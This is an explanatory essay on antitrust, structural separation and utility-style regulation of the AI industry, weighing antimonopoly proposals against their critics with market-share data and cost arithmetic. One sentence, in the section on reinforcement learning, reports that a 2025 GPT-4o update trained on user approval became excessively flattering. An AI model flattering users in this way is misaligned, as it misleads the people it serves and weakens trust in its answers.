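# Antitrust Remedies for AI: The Antimonopoly Case and Its Critics

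## Antitrust, utility regulation and the AI supply chain

Artificial intelligence depends on a few large companies. Nvidia designs most of the chips, Amazon, Microsoft and Google run most of the world's cloud computing, and Anthropic and OpenAI collect most of what businesses pay to build on AI models. Some legal scholars and campaigners think this concentration causes harms that people usually blame on the technology itself, such as bias, loss of privacy and damage to journalism. Proposals for changing who controls the industry include antitrust lawsuits, rules like the ones governments wrote for railroads and telephone companies, and publicly provided AI services. Critics mostly accept that big technology companies sometimes abuse their position, but they doubt that restructuring the industry would leave the public better off.

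### What antitrust law forbids

Antitrust law prohibits anticompetitive mergers, anticompetitive agreements and monopolizing conduct. In the United States it comes mainly from two statutes. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, such as price-fixing among rivals, and forbids monopolizing a market or attempting to do so. The Clayton Act of 1914 also bans mergers that may substantially lessen competition. Federal agencies, states and private parties enforce these laws mostly by suing particular companies over particular acts.

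Having a monopoly is legal. In *United States v. Grinnell* (1966), the Supreme Court required a plaintiff to prove both that a company has monopoly power and that it gained or kept that power by something other than a better product, business skill or luck. So a company that wins nearly every customer by designing the best chip has broken no law, and it can charge those customers a high price. It may well break the law, though, if it then makes them promise to buy from nobody else. If part of the AI supply chain is a natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can do the work at lower total cost than several could, a court may find high concentration but no misconduct.

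Monopoly power is also harder to prove than a large market share suggests. In *Antitrust and Platform Monopoly* (2021), the antitrust scholar Hovenkamp defined market power as the ability to profit by holding output below the competitive level and raising prices unreasonably above cost. Courts usually infer it from a company's share of a "relevant market", a group of close substitutes. This method forces them to decide, for example, whether or not online advertising competes with older kinds of advertising, when in fact it competes with them somewhat. Economists increasingly prefer to measure directly how output responds to a change in price, but judges have been slow to accept this.

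A judge who finds an antitrust violation then decides separately what remedy to order. A conduct remedy requires the company to do something or stop doing something, such as ending its exclusive contracts. A structural remedy changes the company itself, usually by making it sell a business. For example, AT&T gave up its local telephone companies under a settlement that took effect in 1984. A violation doesn't always lead to a structural remedy. In the government's case over Google's search engine, a judge found in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, but in 2025 declined to make it sell its Chrome browser.

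### Utility regulation

Utility regulation applies whether or not a company has done anything wrong. When Congress set up the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887, it required every interstate railroad to charge reasonable rates and to stop favoring some shippers over others. A farmer who could reach only one railroad had no way to shop around, and the rules applied however the railroad had gained that position. The Communications Act of 1934 put similar duties on telephone companies. They had to serve anyone who reasonably asked, without unjust discrimination, and to connect with other companies' networks when the regulator ordered it.

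Lawyers call rules of this kind, which a legislature or agency sets in advance for a whole industry, ex ante regulation. Antitrust mostly works ex post, after the conduct in question. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) criticize antitrust for this timing. Cases take years, each one deals with one company's behavior, and over four decades courts have narrowed many of the doctrines a plaintiff would need. They would keep antitrust enforcement and add regulation to it.

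Hovenkamp prefers antitrust to regulation because antitrust treats each company separately. He argues that regulation works for electric power, air travel or telecommunications because the firms in each industry share a technology and deal with customers in similar ways. Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google have little in common beyond being very large and partly digital, so a single set of rules would suit them poorly. He was writing about consumer platforms, before ChatGPT existed. His argument applies to some parts of the AI industry better than others, because companies that rent out computing power resemble one another far more than Apple resembles Facebook.

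Antitrust law and utility regulation can apply to the same company. AT&T was regulated under the Communications Act of 1934 for fifty years before an antitrust suit forced it to give up its local companies.

### The four layers

Narechania and Sitaraman divide the AI supply chain into chips, cloud computing, models and applications. The layers matter for law because a company's power over its customers depends on which layer it operates in, and because some companies operate in several.

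The bottom layer of the AI supply chain is chips, chiefly graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out many calculations in parallel. Nvidia designs its chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, supplies the machines that print the smallest circuits, and they cost up to $200 million each. The finished chips go to data center owners. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, cost about $40,000.

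Cloud companies buy chips by the tens of thousands, install them in data centers and rent out computing power over the internet. Their customers include AI developers, who need computing power to train a model on large amounts of data and to run the model each time someone uses it.

Some model developers keep the model on computers they control and sell access through an application programming interface, or API, which lets other companies' programs send requests to the model. Others publish the model for anyone to download from a hub such as Hugging Face. Application companies build products on either kind of model and sell them to the public or to businesses. When Narechania and Sitaraman wrote, OpenAI's ChatGPT application used the company's GPT-4 model, which ran in Microsoft's cloud on chips that Nvidia designed and TSMC made.

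Google operates at nearly every level of the AI supply chain. It designs chips called TPUs, runs a cloud, trains the Gemini models and sells applications. It also supplies its competitors. *AI: Google's TPU Moment* (Parekh, 2026) reported in October 2026 that OpenAI planned to buy Google's chips, that Oracle would offer them in its own cloud, and that Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing showed roughly $400 billion of computing commitments tied to the chips. A supplier that competes with its customers could favor its own models over theirs, and many antimonopoly proposals are meant to address that situation.

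Mergers can also link layers of the supply chain. Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, which would give the leading chip designer control of the main site where developers find open models. According to *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026), the US Department of Justice is asking whether the deal would close off that channel or tie its users to Nvidia's hardware, and ten civil-society organizations have urged European authorities to investigate. Nvidia promises to keep the site open to all chipmakers. Merger thresholds based on revenue can miss small companies that hold important positions in the supply chain. The European Union would not normally review this deal, because its usual threshold requires at least two of the companies to have more than €250 million of turnover in the EU, and Hugging Face earns only about $150 million a year.

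### Market shares in 2024 and 2026

Narechania and Sitaraman collected estimates, mostly from 2023 press reports, that Nvidia had between 80 and 95 percent of the market for GPUs used in AI. More recent figures seem to conflict. In August 2026, the Chinese business site 虎嗅网's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026) put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at about 90 percent. In November, Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) reported that Nvidia supplied about three-fifths of AI computing power.

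Both figures could be right. The 90 percent figure may count only chips sold on the open market, while the 60 percent figure may count all computing power, including Google's TPUs. Google was the only direct customer for those chips until 2026, according to *AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power. Neither news report gives its method, so this is a guess, but the gap between the figures is not good evidence that Nvidia's position has collapsed. Hovenkamp's problem of market definition arises here too, because a plaintiff suing Nvidia would want Google's in-house chips excluded from the relevant market and Nvidia would want them included. Either way, rivals are making some headway, with AMD's data-center revenue more than doubling in a year to $6.7 billion a quarter.

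The evidence on cloud computing is clearer. Narechania and Sitaraman described three dominant firms, with Amazon above 30 percent, Microsoft near 20 and Google further back. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) gave the three a combined 61 percent of spending in the third quarter of 2023, 62 percent a year later and 63 percent a year after that. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas 2026) reported Synergy's figures for the third quarter of 2026 as 26 percent for Amazon, 19 for Microsoft and 16 for Google, or 61 in all. Their combined share has hardly changed in three years, while quarterly spending rose from $68 billion to $168 billion. Google has gained on Amazon, and the smaller providers now include newcomers such as SpaceX, with 3 percent, and Anthropic, with 2. Synergy's chief analyst expects many of the newcomers to struggle to make a profit and some to merge.

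Ownership of AI hardware has become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

The most detailed recent figures on model providers' market shares come from Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, which draws on a September 2026 survey of nearly 400 decision-makers at American companies. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so its estimates should be treated with some caution. It estimates that Anthropic receives 55 percent of what businesses spend on access to language models through APIs, OpenAI 31 percent and Google 9 percent. A year earlier, the shares were 40, 27 and 21 percent. The market is very concentrated but also unsettled, since Google lost more than half its share in twelve months. These figures exclude consumers who use ChatGPT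 or Gemini directly.

Open models, which anyone can download, account for 19 percent of business use but only 4 percent of spending. Their lower price explains the whole difference. 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, gives Menlo's average prices as 13 cents per million tokens (fragments of text) for open models and about 70 cents for closed ones, and at those prices a 19 percent share of use comes to almost exactly 4 percent of spending. Chinese developers receive 89 percent of the spending on open models. The market looks like two or three firms and a fringe when measured by spending, but measuring it by use shows that a cheap alternative handles nearly a fifth of the work.

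Applications are the most crowded layer, but model developers are entering it too. Menlo estimates that annual spending on the developers' own coding tools grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year, out of $34 billion for all AI coding products. Independent companies, which make up the rest, nearly tripled their sales over the same period, and many of them buy models from the developers they compete with.

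### The parties and the purpose of antitrust

Tejas Narechania, who teaches law at Berkeley, argued in a 2022 article, *Machine Learning as a Natural Monopoly*, that the economics of machine learning favor a single supplier. Ganesh Sitaraman, of Vanderbilt, had co-written a book on public options (public services that compete with private ones) and a casebook on the regulation of networks, platforms and utilities. Their joint article combines these interests.

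In *Envisioning and Governing AI in the Public Interest*, the Open Markets Institute, a Washington advocacy group, names Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI as the corporations in charge of the change AI is bringing. The group's model for dealing with them is the regulation of railroads, telecommunications and utilities.

Their opponents, the antitrust traditionalists, are a looser group who judge conduct and remedies case by case, by proven effects on price, output, quality and innovation. Herbert Hovenkamp, of the University of Pennsylvania, co-wrote the field's leading treatise and is the most useful of them here, partly because he opposes leaving technology companies alone. He complains of a bias against enforcement that has "haunted antitrust since the late twentieth century". Others, including Geoffrey Manne of the International Center for Law & Economics, see little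 need to change the law.

For traditionalists, antitrust exists to stop companies from using market power to harm the consumers, workers and suppliers they deal with. They don't treat size alone as an offense, since a huge company can still face stiff competition. Hovenkamp also objects to the idea that antitrust protects "the competitive process", because a judge can't check any result against it the way they can against measures such as prices and output.

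Antimonopoly advocates think a focus on prices and product quality leaves out most of what people originally feared about monopoly. Senator John Sherman likened the trusts to kings when he defended the bill that became the Sherman Act. Narechania and Sitaraman warn that an AI oligopoly could raise prices and worsen products, but also create national security vulnerabilities, widen inequality, and give a handful of companies outsized influence over what the public reads and what politicians do. They define antimonopoly tools as any policies that address the economic, political or social drawbacks of monopoly, and antitrust is one of several.

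Suppose most Americans got their news from one company's chatbot, which was free, accurate and better than its rivals. A traditionalist would ask how the company gained that position and, finding no anticompetitive conduct, would drop the matter. An antimonopoly advocate would still consider the company's influence a problem. But "too much influence" gives a judge no obvious limit to apply, which is a reason to leave the problem to Congress or a regulator instead of a court.

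Someone who holds the narrow view of antitrust can still want utility rules for AI. Economists who care just about price and output have long accepted regulation where a second set of tracks or wires would only add to the cost. For them, the case for utility rules depends on whether machine learning has similar costs.

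## Whether machine learning is a natural monopoly

Economists define natural monopoly by cost. Let C(Q) stand for what one firm spends to produce a quantity Q. Costs are subadditive when one firm can produce a given total more cheaply than two firms that divide it between them, whatever the division:

C(Q1 + Q2) < C(Q1) + C(Q2)

The number of firms in the market today plays no part in the definition, and neither does misconduct.

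A software developer spends a fixed amount F to write a program and a small amount c on each unit it supplies, so the total cost of supplying Q units is C(Q) = F + cQ. Two firms that divide the market each pay F, so a single firm would save exactly F, whatever the size of the market. As sales grow, though, F becomes a smaller share of total cost, and duplicating it matters less. Much of the disagreement about AI is over how large F is relative to other costs.

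### Narechania's argument

Narechania applied this idea to machine learning in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* argues that some applications may be natural monopolies, where development and training are expensive and network effects are strong.

He began with the economics of software, which takes skilled labor to write but costs almost nothing to copy. Machine learning adds the cost of training, the long computation that sets a model's internal parameters. After training, each query costs little to answer, so the average computing cost per query falls as queries accumulate. He concluded that these applications "seem computationally subadditive".

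Narechania also argued that data might give the first application to reach the market an insurmountable lead. Its developer can learn what real customers ask for, train on that information, improve the product and attract more customers, who supply more data. Narechania and Sitaraman extend the argument to foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build. They point out that sites such as Reddit, once free sources of training text, have begun to charge for it, so latecomers must pay for data that earlier developers got free. They expect only one or a few foundation models to emerge for many kinds of application.

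If competition can only duplicate costs or end in monopoly, public oversight will usually work better than competition. Utility regulation covers service as well as rates. Narechania's examples for machine learning are mostly service rules, such as limits on intrusive data collection and protection against algorithmic redlining, in which software denies a service to particular neighborhoods or groups.

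Narechania conceded that writing software costs little compared with building a power plant and a grid, so competition in software wastes less than competition in electricity would. He also conceded that different products can share a market. For example, one song recommender might match genres while another matches lyrics, and listeners could support both.

The concession about cost has weakened as training has become more expensive, which helps his case. OpenAI spent more than $100 million training GPT-4, and later estimates put the largest runs at about $1 billion. He has also widened his claim. In an interview summarized in TalksOnLaw's *Regulating AI as a Natural Monopoly*, he says rising costs may push AI toward natural monopoly "or natural oligopoly", a market that a few firms can serve at the lowest cost. The wider claim is more plausible, but it gives less support to the traditional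 remedy of a single regulated supplier.

### What a second firm costs

In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), philosopher Simon Goldstein and law professor Peter Salib reply that the fixed cost is small relative to the market it opens up. They roughly estimate that a leading developer spends $1 billion to train a model and $5 billion to serve its users, and takes in more than $10 billion in revenue. Both favor regulating AI's dangers but object to antimonopoly tools.

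On those figures, one firm serving everybody spends $6 billion. Two firms sharing the same users each pay $1 billion for training and split the other $5 billion, so together they spend $7 billion. Costs are subadditive, so this market meets the formal definition of a natural monopoly. But the second firm raises the total cost by only a sixth. A 10% price cut would save buyers as much as the second training run costs, and competition often lowers prices by more than that.

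So the definition alone doesn't justify regulation. Film-making has the same cost structure, as CORE Econ's *The firm and its customers* explains. The first copy of a film costs a great deal and further copies cost very little, yet film studios compete hard.

The result depends on what the fixed cost includes. The cost of a single training run excludes failed runs, experiments and researchers' pay. Goldstein and Salib themselves write that the leading developers put all their profits, and hundreds of billions of dollars from investors, into research and development. If research adds $4 billion to each firm's costs in the example, one firm spends $10 billion and two together spend $15 billion, so duplication raises total spending by half instead of a sixth.

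That extra $4 billion may not be waste. A second railroad between the same cities duplicates the first, but two laboratories may try different ideas, one of which fails. Goldstein and Salib think nobody can forecast which research will work, and that the only way to find out is to let many companies try. The cost of serving users also supports their case. Narechania and Sitaraman acknowledge that answering millions of queries takes substantial investment. As that cost grows, a second training run adds proportionally less to the total.

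### Fast following

Goldstein and Salib also argue that a new competitor can match the leader's model some months later for much less money, a strategy known as fast following. They cite an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months. They also rely on scaling laws, the observed pattern that large increases in computing power bring modest improvements in performance. A company with far less computing power can therefore come fairly close to the leader.

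They say railroads would have been a much less harmful monopoly if the cost of laying track had halved every eight months in the nineteenth century. The textbook theory of natural monopoly leaves out such changes. Knowledge Problem's *Economic Foundations* describes it as a snapshot in which technology and demand stay fixed, and notes that both assumptions had failed for electricity by the 1970s.

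Their main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that reported in late 2024 that it had trained its V3 model for just over $5 million. V3 performed much better than GPT-4, released 21 months earlier, and slightly worse than OpenAI's best model at the time. Prices have also fallen fast. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens for o3 in the first half of 2025, and $1.25 for its more capable successor, GPT-5, that August.

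But the eight-month halving can't explain all of this. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion today would still cost about $600 million in six months. Over 21 months, GPT-4's $100 million would fall to about $16 million, three times what DeepSeek reported for a better model. Part of the gap comes from accounting, because DeepSeek's figure excludes the research that made cheap training possible. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure excludes research too, and that anyone can now repeat DeepSeek's run for about $5 million. Their answer is a good one for copying V3, but a company that wants to stay close to the leaders has to pay for new research every year.

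Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, may explain more of the gap. American developers have accused Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of distilling their models. To the extent that this is true, the followers' low costs depend on the leaders' heavy spending. Leaders can try to detect and block distillation, and governments can try to prohibit it. If they succeeded, the leaders would keep their head start longer and gain market power, so restrictions on distillation affect competition as well as security.

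Goldstein and Salib cite another Epoch AI finding, from 2024, that the cost of training the largest models was doubling every eight months. Building next year's model therefore gets more expensive even as catching up with last year's gets cheaper, which would produce a few leaders and many followers. The 2026 market looks roughly like this. Anthropic and OpenAI collect most of what businesses pay, while open models handle a good deal of work for very little money.

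Goldstein and Salib expect something like this, because they think leaders can charge monopoly prices only for tasks that no open model can do. This spending pattern suggests that customers highly value those tasks, or the reliability and support that come with a closed model. Open models' lag of a few months can therefore be worth a lot of money to closed-model companies. But it hasn't protected any particular company, and Google's API share has shrunk.

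### User data and reinforcement learning

The data argument has held up less well. Until late 2024, developers improved models mostly by training them on more human writing. Goldstein and Salib say the main method is now reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers. Developers build the problems and virtual environments themselves, so they need little data from users. Training on user approval can even make a model worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 when an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering.

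Narechania and Sitaraman had listed reinforcement learning among the techniques that make user data more valuable. The two pairs are thinking of different uses of the technique. A larger customer base improves a model that learns from its customers' reactions, but not one that learns from mathematics problems. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (2026), published by the Mercatus Center, likewise concludes that competition authorities have overstated the data advantages of large platforms and that acting early on those fears could harm innovation.

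The cost problem remains even without the network effect, because good training environments are expensive to build and cheap to reuse, so they add to F. User data could also become important again for work that developers can't easily simulate. Goldstein and Salib give the example of an AI that learns an electrician's job by watching through a camera and directing a person's hands, though they doubt that the amount of data would matter more than the design of the training.

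### Market power as a reward

Even if AI turned out to be a natural monopoly, Goldstein and Salib would leave it alone for now. Patents encourage invention by giving inventors a temporary monopoly, and a leading AI developer's head start could provide the same incentive. Goldstein and Salib draw on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who won the Nobel Prize in 2025, for the idea of a "sweet spot" with enough competition to motivate companies and enough profit to reward them. A market with about four leaders and followers close behind might be near it.

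It might, but they don't measure where AI lies on that curve, and their reasoning would apply equally to two leading firms or eight. AEI's *In AI, Bigger Firms Mean Faster Progress* goes further and treats market structure as a result of innovation, which would make the number of firms a poor guide to policy. Goldstein and Salib's argument also depends on followers remaining free to catch up, but a company can spend its profits on keeping rivals out.

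Goldstein and Salib's case against rate regulation is stronger. OpenStax's *Regulating Natural Monopolies* describes two methods. Under cost-plus regulation, a company may charge enough to cover its costs plus a reasonable profit. Under a price cap, the regulator fixes a maximum price for some years, and the company keeps whatever it saves. A cap based on o3's original price would have been obsolete by the time GPT-5 arrived. Cost-plus regulation would require officials to decide which failed experiments customers should pay for, and Goldstein and Salib think that would let the government direct research.

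These objections apply to price controls on a single licensed supplier, but they are much weaker against a rule that limits what data a company may collect. Narechania and Sitaraman also want utility rules partly to increase competition among the businesses that depend on a bottleneck. Goldstein and Salib are more sympathetic to that aim, but they point out that a government can't sensibly pursue more competition and a managed monopoly in the same market.

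### If the money runs out

Strong competition can end in consolidation when fixed costs are high. Goldstein and Salib illustrate this with ping-pong balls. If two factories could each supply the whole world, they would cut prices to the cost of making one more ball, and neither would recover the cost of building its factory. Yet Goldstein and Salib also describe a prosperous future in which AI companies charge little more than the cost of running their models. A developer charging so little would struggle to pay for its next training run unless investors covered the difference. Many investors now do this for the leading developers, which lose money mainly because they spend so heavily on research and growth.

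Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that an AI bust like the railroads' could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. After the Panic of 1893, bankers such as J. P. Morgan reorganized many bankrupt American railroads into a few large systems.

The most likely buyers of failing AI companies in a bust have other sources of income. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* argues that Amazon, Microsoft and Google can absorb short-term losses on AI products while they earn money from renting out computing power. Antitrust law might not stop them from buying a bankrupt laboratory, because courts sometimes allow an otherwise illegal merger if the target is failing and has no better buyer. Sherer's Open Markets Institute report, *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*,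 urges governments to prepare to turn down large technology companies that ask for help. But refusing to rescue anyone could concentrate the industry further, because a specialized AI developer would probably run out of money long before Google did.

Open models offer some protection in a bust, because anyone who has downloaded one can keep using it after its developer closes. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* predicts that a bust would concentrate the industry, but suggests that open models could support later innovation, much as abandoned infrastructure did after earlier booms.

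Wheeler's warning remains a conditional forecast, and cloud spending was still growing fast in late 2026. The warning also concerns finance more than production costs. A bust could leave two firms in a market that could have supported five, and the right response would be to scrutinize the mergers rather than declare a natural monopoly.

### McNish's five requirements

If nearly all software passes the subadditivity test, regulators need a stricter one. *The Old Natural Monopoly Solution to the New Big Tech Problem* (McNish, 2026) adapts one from Hovenkamp's work, with five requirements that an asset must meet before the government regulates it as a natural monopoly. McNish applies the test to search and social media, but it also works for AI models.

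An asset is a natural monopoly only if its economies of scale never run out, either because average cost keeps falling or because of network effects that users can't escape. Frontier models, the most capable at any given time, plausibly have average costs that keep falling. But they lack such network effects, because a person can keep ChatGPT and Claude on the same phone, much as drivers work for both Uber and Lyft. Competing versions of the asset must also differ very little, but models differ in personality and in how well they write code, and Goldstein and Salib expect many customers to pay for more than one.

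McNish would regulate particular assets instead of whole companies, so the asset must be separable from the rest of the business without great loss. Many developers already sell access to their models separately from their own applications, which suggests that models could meet this requirement. The asset must also have looked like a natural monopoly for a long time. McNish recalls that Microsoft's power over personal computers seemed alarming in the late 1990s but faded over the next decade. ChatGPT is four years old, and the ranking of model developers still changes from year to year.

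Finally, regulation must serve a compelling social purpose. McNish says lower prices will almost never be enough, but influence over what the public reads could be.

Frontier models fail McNish's test on differentiation and on time, so the test doesn't support regulating them as utilities now. A web index, the database behind a search engine, comes closer to passing. Google's covers about 45 billion pages and Microsoft's about 7 billion, and many large websites block unfamiliar crawlers, the programs that collect pages for an index. A chatbot that looks things up online needs such an index. Cloud computing fits the test less well than Narechania and Sitaraman would expect, since McNish lists the market for Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services among those where a few large firms can compete adequately.

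Narechania and Sitaraman would object to the waiting period because they think delay lets companies entrench themselves economically and politically, after which regulation may never come. McNish worries more that regulating too early would preserve a monopoly that innovation would have ended. Both have happened before. For models, the turnover among leaders favors waiting, provided that regulators monitor mergers in the meantime.

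### Bias, privacy and the missing customer

Narechania's 2022 article also suggested that many familiar problems with machine learning, such as bias and loss of privacy, might be problems of market power. A company with no serious rivals can neglect quality, including accuracy and privacy.

Narechania and Sitaraman give the example of a supplier that controls the market for cancer-diagnosis software because it owns the data such software needs. It can therefore charge more and invest less in accuracy. Its control of the data is realistic, since Google made a deal with the hospital system Ascension for access to patient records to train medical AI. They present competition as a complement to rules that address bias directly, and don't promise that it would cure bias.

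Patients rarely choose diagnostic software, which weakens the example. *AI Bias Liability*, a study of who should pay for biased AI, describes an expert intermediary, typically a clinician in medicine, who decides whether to use a product. Patients bear the consequences of its errors, and Vandersluis and Savulescu explain that diagnostic algorithms can perform materially worse for groups that are scarce in the training data.

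Suppose a hospital compares two programs. The first is right for 96 percent of patients in the majority group but only 80 percent of those in a minority group that makes up a twentieth of the total. The second is right for 94 percent of patients in both groups. A hospital that looks at average accuracy will choose the first, which scores 95.2 percent, and competing suppliers will learn to build programs like it, so competition that works as intended will make the bias worse.

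More suppliers could also mean less data for each. If five companies divide the available records, none may have enough cases from a small group of patients to diagnose them well, whereas a single company with all the records might. The economies of scale that raise concerns about monopoly would help these patients, as long as someone required the company to use its data to serve them.

Competition would help more if hospitals had reason to care about the 80 percent. A regulator could require suppliers to publish accuracy for each group, or courts could hold hospitals liable for using a program they knew was unreliable for some patients. The incentives are weaker when police buy facial recognition software, another of Narechania and Sitaraman's examples, because the person it wrongly identifies isn't a customer of either the police or the supplier.

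Competition can also protect customers' privacy, because someone who dislikes how a chatbot company handles conversations can switch if a comparable service treats them better. Narechania and Sitaraman cite research by Yifei Wang that found a causal link between competition and privacy. But a person whose photograph a company copied from the internet to train a facial recognition system has no account to cancel, and competing companies might each copy the same photograph. Rules on data collection and on accuracy for each group would protect these people however many suppliers the market had, so the case for such rules doesn't depend on machine learning being a natural monopoly.

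## Breaking up and separating companies

A company that already controls something its rivals need can dominate an AI market even if its costs are no lower than theirs. The Open Markets Institute's *AI in the Public Interest* (2023) argues that a handful of large technology companies are extending older monopolies into AI in this way, and are bringing smaller developers under their influence through investments and partnerships. The large companies' advantages include cloud computing, user data and established channels to customers. *Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI* (2024), a roadmap the institute wrote with the software company Mozilla, warns about exclusive partnerships and self-preferencing, in which a company favors its own products over those of rivals who depend on it.

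Antitrust lawyers call it input foreclosure when a company keeps rivals from something they need, such as chips, and customer foreclosure when it keeps them from buyers, for example by making its own chatbot the default on a phone. In *Monopolization in Generative AI Market*, Slawson fears that companies with monopolies in chips, cloud computing and operating systems will use these tactics to win in AI even if their AI products are worse.

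This differs from natural monopoly and can call for a different remedy. If one firm can supply computing power more cheaply than several, splitting it into competing halves raises costs, and regulating its service makes more sense. If the firm is using its cloud to win customers for its AI model, the government can make it give up the model but let it keep the whole cloud. Both problems can occur together, as when a railroad is the only line a town can support and also favors coal from its own mine.

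The market of 2026 only partly fits the institute's diagnosis. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Don't Freeze the AI Race at the Starting Line* points out that OpenAI is the most visible company in consumer AI and that Anthropic seems to lead among businesses. Google has a cloud, a search engine and a phone operating system, yet businesses spend far less on its model APIs than on Anthropic's or OpenAI's. So far, control of the cloud hasn't let its owners choose which model wins. But it has been very profitable, and the cloud companies earn money whichever model wins because the leading developers rent much of their computing power from them.

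Investments are harder to challenge under antitrust law than outright purchases. AI Now Institute complains that Britain's competition authority in 2024 dropped its review of Microsoft's partnership with the French developer Mistral because it didn't think the two had "ceased to be distinct" companies. Some of these ties have since loosened. For example, PYMNTS reported in April 2026 that Microsoft had ended its exclusive access to OpenAI's technology.

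### Separating the cloud from models

Structural separation keeps a firm out of a line of business, or makes it sell one. The Hepburn Act of 1906 barred railroads from carrying most goods they had produced or had an interest in. A railroad that owned a coal mine could charge a rival mine more, or leave the rival's coal waiting when freight cars were scarce, which a railroad without a mine had no reason to do.

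Narechania and Sitaraman like separation partly because it is simple to enforce, since any company in the forbidden business has broken the rule. The Hepburn Act proved harder to enforce. In 1909 the Supreme Court decided that a railroad could still carry coal from a mining company whose shares it owned, and the government spent years in court over mining companies that were independent mainly on paper. A rule for AI would face the same difficulty, because minority stakes and long computing contracts connect so many AI companies.

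Narechania and Sitaraman would separate cloud computing from AI models and applications. Cloud companies would sell computing power to any customer, much as utilities sell electricity. The two professors would let these companies keep designing chips for now, because developing chips and data centers together may bring gains. AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* suggests that governments might also stop chip designers from investing in AI developers.

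Suppose a cloud company spends $60 to provide computing power that it sells to an independent developer for $100. The developer has $20 of other costs, so it must charge its own customers at least $120 to break even. The cloud company also sells a model and has the same $20 of other costs, so it can provide the same service at a cost of $80. If it charges $110, it makes $30 on each sale, while the developer would lose $10 on each sale by matching that price.

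Yet the cloud company would have earned $40 by selling computing power to the developer and letting it make the sale. Undercutting a good customer is profitable only if it brings in enough new business, or if the customer's departure leads to larger profits later. Economists who doubt that companies often extend monopolies this way rely on similar arithmetic. Narechania and Sitaraman think AI could be an exception, because customers who have built products on one company's system find it costly to leave. The cloud company can also hurt the developer without changing its prices, by giving its own team new chips first or copying the developer's products.

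Separation removes the motive for this, but it doesn't make computing power cheaper. An independent cloud company could still charge $100 for computing power that costs it $60, and customers who might have paid $110 for the integrated company's model could now pay $120 or more. Economists call this double marginalization, because two companies each add a markup where an integrated company would add only one. So Narechania and Sitaraman would combine separation with a duty to serve everyone at published prices.

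The rule would also need a minimum size threshold. Anthropic is now a small cloud provider, so a flat ban on owning both a cloud and a model would apply to one of the companies it was supposed to protect. The Open Markets Institute would apply separation only to the largest platforms.

### Nondiscrimination rules

A nondiscrimination rule would let the cloud company keep its model but require it to treat the independent developer as it treats itself. The company would publish its $100 price and charge its own model division the same amount. But that payment never leaves the company, so the company could keep selling its model for $110. The model division would report a loss of $10 on each sale and the cloud division a profit of $40. A regulator would have to examine the accounts to catch this, and also check who received the newest chips and when.

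Narechania and Sitaraman consider nondiscrimination rules second best to separation because regulators must either monitor the company closely or wait for complaints from customers, who may be afraid to accuse a supplier they can't do without. They would still use such rules where separation might do too much damage, including in chips. They cite a report that Nvidia preferred not to give large allocations to companies trying to compete with it.

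The Open Markets Institute extended its case for separation to driverless cars in 2026. Its *Right of Way* calls for separating Waymo from Google Maps, both owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, and warns that robotaxi monopolies would threaten public transit and local democracy. A company that owns both could steer Maps users toward its own cars and away from the bus, much as a railroad could favor its own coal. But Waymo still competes with taxis, Uber and public transit, so the argument depends on a monopoly that hasn't yet formed.

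### The traditionalist case against breakups

Hovenkamp argues that breaking up large platforms would hurt consumers and most of the platforms' suppliers, including their workers. These companies benefit from economies of scale and also from economies of scope, meaning they can make several products together more cheaply than separate firms could.

The International Center for Law & Economics' *Spotlight* (2026), which opposes a California bill against self-preferencing by the largest platforms, offers evidence for this. It cites a 2007 review by the economists Lafontaine and Slade, who found that companies usually combine stages of production for efficiency, and that evidence of harm was weak even in natural monopolies and tight oligopolies. In a more recent field experiment, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay simulated the removal of Amazon's own brands from its store. Consumer surplus, the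 difference between what shoppers were willing to pay and what they paid, fell by 5.5 percent, mostly because shoppers had fewer products to choose from.

This evidence counts against an economy-wide ban on self-preferencing, but it applies less directly to cloud computing. A battery maker can sell through other stores if Amazon favors its own brand, whereas an AI developer that loses its computing supplier may be unable to run its model. The experiment also couldn't measure the loss from products that rivals never developed because they expected Amazon to copy them.

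Another objection is that a breakup should be tied to what the company did wrong. In *United States v. Microsoft* (2001), a federal appeals court threw out an order to split Microsoft in two, although it agreed that the company had illegally protected its Windows monopoly. The court said a judge needs clearer evidence that the illegal conduct created or preserved the monopoly before restructuring a company. Many AI proposals would separate companies that no court has found to have broken the law, which the law professor Barnett (2026) calls "precrime antitrust".

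A mistaken breakup is also harder to correct than a mistaken order about contracts, because a judge can amend the order within months, while a divided company is hard to put back together.

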